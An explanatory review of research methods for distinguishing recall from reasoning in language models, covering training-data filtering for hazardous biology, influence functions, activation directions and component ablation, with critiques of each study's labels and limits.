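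The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a long list. This cut 8.4% of the documents from the main phase of training and 9.4% from a shorter final phase. A milder version used a second program to check the flagged documents in the final phase and kept those it classified as harmless. The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

The filtered models did no better than chance on the version of WMDP that hides the answer options. They also scored below the ordinary model on the robust multiple-choice questions. Filtering did not noticeably lower scores on the 53 non-biology subjects in MMLU or on tests of reading and everyday physical sense.

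Because the models differed only in their training text, comparing them can show cause and effect, which questioning a single finished model can't. The ordinary model's advantage on the hazard questions came from less than a tenth of its documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for scientific knowledge because it is precise and comes from a small share of the text. By the same logic, general reasoning ability should mostly survive filtering, since a model can also learn it from mathematics, code and ordinary argument. That ability was not enough to answer the hazard questions, at least in models of this size.

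Removing text from a model's training data doesn't show whether that text had taught the model facts or reasoning. Biology articles contain facts, but they also explain why an experiment failed or how to choose between two methods. A model trained without them could do worse on biology questions because it lacks the facts or because it hasn't learned to reason about such problems.

The models were also weak. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the ordinary model passed 50% on the standard WMDP biology questions, and it performed worse than other open models of its size. A much stronger model might work out some of the missing answers from the biology left in its training data.

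### Facts in memory and facts on the page

A second test in the same study shows more directly what the filtered models lacked. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions about the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The models took the test closed-book, with only the question, and open-book, with the abstract in the prompt.

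The filtered models couldn't supply the facts from memory, but they answered well when the abstract provided them, as the ordinary model did. Since the questions were the same both times, poor reading or trouble with the multiple-choice format can't explain the closed-book failures.

The open-book questions were designed to be answered by copying from the passage, so a high score on them shows that a model can read scientific prose, but not that it could use the same facts to solve a problem such as fixing a failed experiment. For example, suppose a school science book explains that blue copper sulfate crystals turn white when heated because they lose water. A pupil can copy from the page what the crystals lose, but to predict what will happen to the white powder in a damp room, the pupil has to see that the change can be reversed, which the page doesn't mention.

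This also limits what the test can show about reasoning mode. If the passage states the answer, writing out steps helps little. A gain from reasoning mode in an open-book test would be good evidence of reasoning only if the questions required something the passage did not state.

The result is also relevant to the argument that public information adds little danger. O'Brien and colleagues note that a model without stored knowledge could still look things up, but they expect limited uplift from this because people could use the same search tool themselves. Zhang and colleagues' uplift study suggests otherwise, at least for beginners.

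### Tracing an answer to its sources

Removal works for a whole subject, but nobody can retrain a large model millions of times to see what each document contributed. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result of that experiment without running it. In one common form, the influence of a training document z on an answer q is

I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L(q) is the model's loss on the answer, which is high when the model assigns the answer a low probability. The gradient ∇L(q) measures how much the loss would change with a small change to each parameter, and ∇L(z) does the same for the document. The score is positive if training on the document makes the answer more probable, and close to zero if the two gradients are unrelated. The term H⁻¹ adjusts for the loss being more sensitive to some parameter changes than to others. For a model with billions of parameters,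 H is far too large to calculate, so researchers use approximations.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied the method to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematics problems that required written steps. The problems were to calculate a two-step expression such as (7 − 4) × 7, find the slope of a line between two points, or solve an equation for x. The researchers then ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each answer.

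The most influential documents often contained the answers to factual questions. Among the top 500, the researchers found the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one, whose questions were more obscure. They found the answers to only two of the smaller model's mathematics problems and none of the larger model's. The sample did contain such answers, including worked steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems, but in documents that had not ranked highly.

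The documents that ranked highly for mathematics problems often showed a method. Documents that showed how to calculate a slope, in code or as a formula, reached the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope problems with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced one slope problem also tended to influence the others, while most factual questions depended on different documents. The pattern mostly disappeared for questions that looked like the mathematics problems but required no reasoning.

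Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models' approach to these problems was "unlike retrieval". This is true of the answers, but less clearly true of the methods. A model that has seen the slope formula in many documents and applies it to new numbers is like a person who adds the numbers from 1 to 137 using a remembered formula. Such a model can handle new cases of a familiar type, but the study doesn't show what it would do without a familiar method.

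Ruis and colleagues examined only a sample of the training data, because ranking all of it for a single question would take about as much computation as training the model. The models could therefore have copied their working from a few rare documents that the sample missed. The researchers think this unlikely for subtraction and multiplication of small numbers, and they are probably right. It would be a more serious concern in a specialist field, where the relevant fact may appear in only a handful of articles.

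### Do influence scores find the right documents?

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) question the rankings, arguing that earlier studies of large models did not verify that highly ranked documents had the relevant property. A document about Warsaw might rank highly for a question on Poland's capital because it states that Warsaw is the capital, or merely because it resembles the question in some other way.

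Researchers tested influence methods by controlling the training text. For a grammar rule, such as the one that makes "the boy hurt himself" correct and "the boy hurt herself" wrong, they trained one model on all the text and another on the same text without the sentences that displayed the rule. If only the first model preferred the correct form, it must have learned the rule from those sentences, and a good influence method should rank them highly. They did the same with facts about the world.

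On average, the highly ranked examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the rule or fact in question. The kind of relevance also varied with the subject, the size of the model and the approximation. The models were small and trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, about 1% of what O'Brien and colleagues used. The objection also applies only partly to Ruis and colleagues, who read many of the top documents and ran their own check. When they removed influential documents from a model's fine-tuning data and retrained it, its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number at random.

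*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that plain keyword search beats gradient-based attribution methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others. Checking an attribution by retraining the model is slow even when it is possible. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of grammar, retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours, or nearly eight months on a single GPU.

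*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a system that retrieves the training passages most similar to an output, because fully calculating the influence of training passages was not feasible. Its developers call this a proxy for influence and not "a faithful or causal account", so a similar passage shows only what the model could have recalled.

### One direction for reasoning and recall

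Other researchers record a model's internal activity instead of studying its training data. As the model processes a question, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. If recall and reasoning are different processes, they might produce different patterns in these numbers.

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, reported a simple trace of this kind. They recorded the activations at the last token of each question, just before the model began to answer, and calculated

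r = (average over reasoning questions) − (average over recall questions)

The result r is a direction in the space of possible activations. If a model had only two activations, and reasoning questions averaged (5, 2) while recall questions averaged (1, 2), r would be the difference, (4, 0), and the first activation would be enough to distinguish the two kinds of question. In four families of real models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, a question's position along r separated the two groups well. Programming tasks, which plausibly need both recall and reasoning, fell near the boundary.

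To label the MMLU-Pro questions as reasoning or recall, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o score each one from 0 to 1 for how much reasoning it seemed to need, and counted anything above 0.5 as reasoning. In each of the other datasets, they gave every question the same label. For example, all the GSM8K problems counted as reasoning, and all the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, counted as recall.

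So the labels describe how a question looks, not how the model answered it. One question labelled as recall asks how fast a sound wave travels if its frequency is four times that of another wave in the same air. One pupil may remember that speed doesn't depend on frequency, while another may work it out from hearing a distant band's high and low notes arrive together. Nwadike and colleagues' point also applies here: a question's class depends on who is answering.

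Hong and colleagues then added a multiple of r to the activations while the model worked on reasoning questions and subtracted it on recall questions. They tuned the amount on separate questions. The table shows accuracy before and after.

| Model | MMLU-Pro, recall | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 41.1% → 48.3% | 24.2% → 33.5% | 49.0% → 53.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37.5% → 50.1% | 29.2% → 44.7% | 61.9% → 63.5% |
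| Mistral 7B | 37.8% → 43.6% | 20.8% → 21.7% | 35.1% → 36.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 19.4% → 25.0% | 11.3% → 16.5% | 11.5% → 12.3% |

These gains suggest that the direction affects the model's answers and is not just a by-product of the wording, though they are uneven and small on GSM8K. On mathematics, pushing the models the other way hurt accuracy more on GSM-Symbolic, which contains altered versions of GSM8K problems, than on the originals. A slight push improved accuracy on the originals a little. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had partly memorized GSM8K, as we would expect of a public benchmark.

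They also selected 184 questions that Llama 3 had answered wrongly and whose position along r contradicted their label. When they pushed the model's internal activity toward the labelled side, it answered 21% of them correctly. But accuracy on these questions started at zero, so it could only rise, and random guessing among ten options would get about 10% right.

### When the signal follows the wording

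A direction that separates mathematics problems from trivia might reflect mathematical vocabulary rather than reasoning. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, examined this in a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with 200 questions of each kind. The questions were again labeled by source, with those from two mathematics datasets counted as reasoning and those from two trivia datasets as factual recall. Nabi avoids calling the second group memorization because a model may answer a factual question without having memorized the answer.

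In a first attempt, question length alone sorted about 96.5% of the questions correctly, since mathematics problems tend to be longer. Nabi then matched the groups for length, which reduced the accuracy of sorting by length to about 65%. After that change, a single direction in the model's activations sorted 99.75% of the questions correctly, but a program using only which words appeared in each question sorted 96% correctly. On 400 questions, that is a difference of about 15, so most of the direction's accuracy could have come from the wording.

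Nabi also compared the model with a version trained further with reinforcement learning. The two groups were still almost perfectly separable, but along a different direction. The cosine between the old and new directions averaged 0.45 across the layers, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. An evaluator who found the direction in one version of a model would have to find it again after further training.

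Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, looked for differences across 24 benchmarks. They labelled each benchmark as a whole, 8 as knowledge and 16 as reasoning, based on what most of its questions seemed to require. They assigned the labels independently of their measurements and accept that many benchmarks mix the two.

Other researchers would have sorted some of them differently. Wang and colleagues count all of MMLU-Pro as reasoning, while Hong and colleagues split it question by question. They also count GPQA's hardest questions as reasoning, although Thapa and colleagues' classifier labeled hardly any of GPQA's medical questions that way.

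One signal, the share of activations close to zero in a model's first few layers, did not differ significantly between the two groups of benchmarks. It also depended heavily on how the prompt ended, and adding "Answer:" to every question changed the order of the benchmarks considerably.

A second signal, the model's activations before it writes anything, looked more promising. Wang and colleagues trained a simple program, called a probe, to predict the correct option from these activations on four multiple-choice benchmarks. On two science and biomedical benchmarks, the probe did clearly better than always guessing the most common option. On a logic benchmark and a mathematics benchmark, it barely beat that baseline in two of the three models. This fits the idea that a recalled answer is available at once, while a reasoned one has yet to be worked out. The contrast remained when the researchers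 swapped the instructions for each type of question.

Difficulty could also explain these results, because a probe can hardly find an answer that the model doesn't have. Qwen2.5 7B scored 94.7% on SciQ, a science benchmark, and 38.6% on the mathematics benchmark when it was not told to think step by step. The probe beat its baseline by 69 points on SciQ and 11 on mathematics. On the biomedical benchmark, where the model scored only 39.9%, the probe beat its baseline by 22 points, not much more than the 18 on logic. Wang and colleagues describe their results as associations and make no causal claims.

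### Switching off parts of a model

Disabling parts of a model can provide evidence about causes. Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, looked for components of Qwen2.5 7B that were more active on either recall or reasoning questions. Disabling the recall components lowered accuracy on recall questions by 15% and on reasoning questions by 2%. Disabling the reasoning components lowered accuracy on reasoning questions by 14% and on recall questions by 3%. Disabling random components of the same size lowered accuracy by about 2% on each type.

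The study is too small and its labels too poor for this to be strong evidence of separate machinery. It used 30 questions of each type, so a 15% drop is only four or five questions. Some of the reasoning questions were puzzles about the grammar of rarely written languages, which do seem to require reasoning. Others came from a template. One stated that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asked which continent Paris is in. It counted as reasoning, though most people could answer it from memory, just as they could answer "What is the capital of France?", which counted as recall.

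Fartale and colleagues also report that early layers support recall and deeper layers support reasoning. But when they repeated the analysis on different parts of the data, only layers 1, 2 and 18 of 28 consistently favored reasoning. Fifteen other layers, reaching as deep as layer 25, consistently favored recall.

### Who can use these methods?

| Method | What an evaluator needs | Subjects studied so far |
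|---|---|---|
| Removing text and training again | The training data and enough computing power to train a model | Proxy questions on hazardous biology |
| Closed-book and open-book questions | Only the ability to question the model | Proxy questions on hazardous biology |
| Influence functions | The model's parameters and its training data | Simple mathematics, general facts, grammar |
| Internal signals | The model's parameters | Mathematics, logic, trivia, general science, medicine |

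Outside evaluators usually have no access to the parameters or training data of the leading proprietary models. Several developers say they filter hazardous material out of their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues reviewed these statements in 2025 and found that none gave precise details of what the developer had removed or how it had checked the result. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a particular body of literature was or wasn't in a model's training data.

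Open-weight models are easier to study because anyone can record their activations, but few developers also publish the training data. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered and unfiltered models so that others could compare them but, as a precaution, did not release the text they had filtered out.

An outside group could already look for internal signals of recall or reasoning in an open-weight model as it answers a hazard evaluation. The group would first need labels showing which questions call for recall and which for reasoning, and nobody seems to have published these for WMDP or the Virology Capabilities Test.
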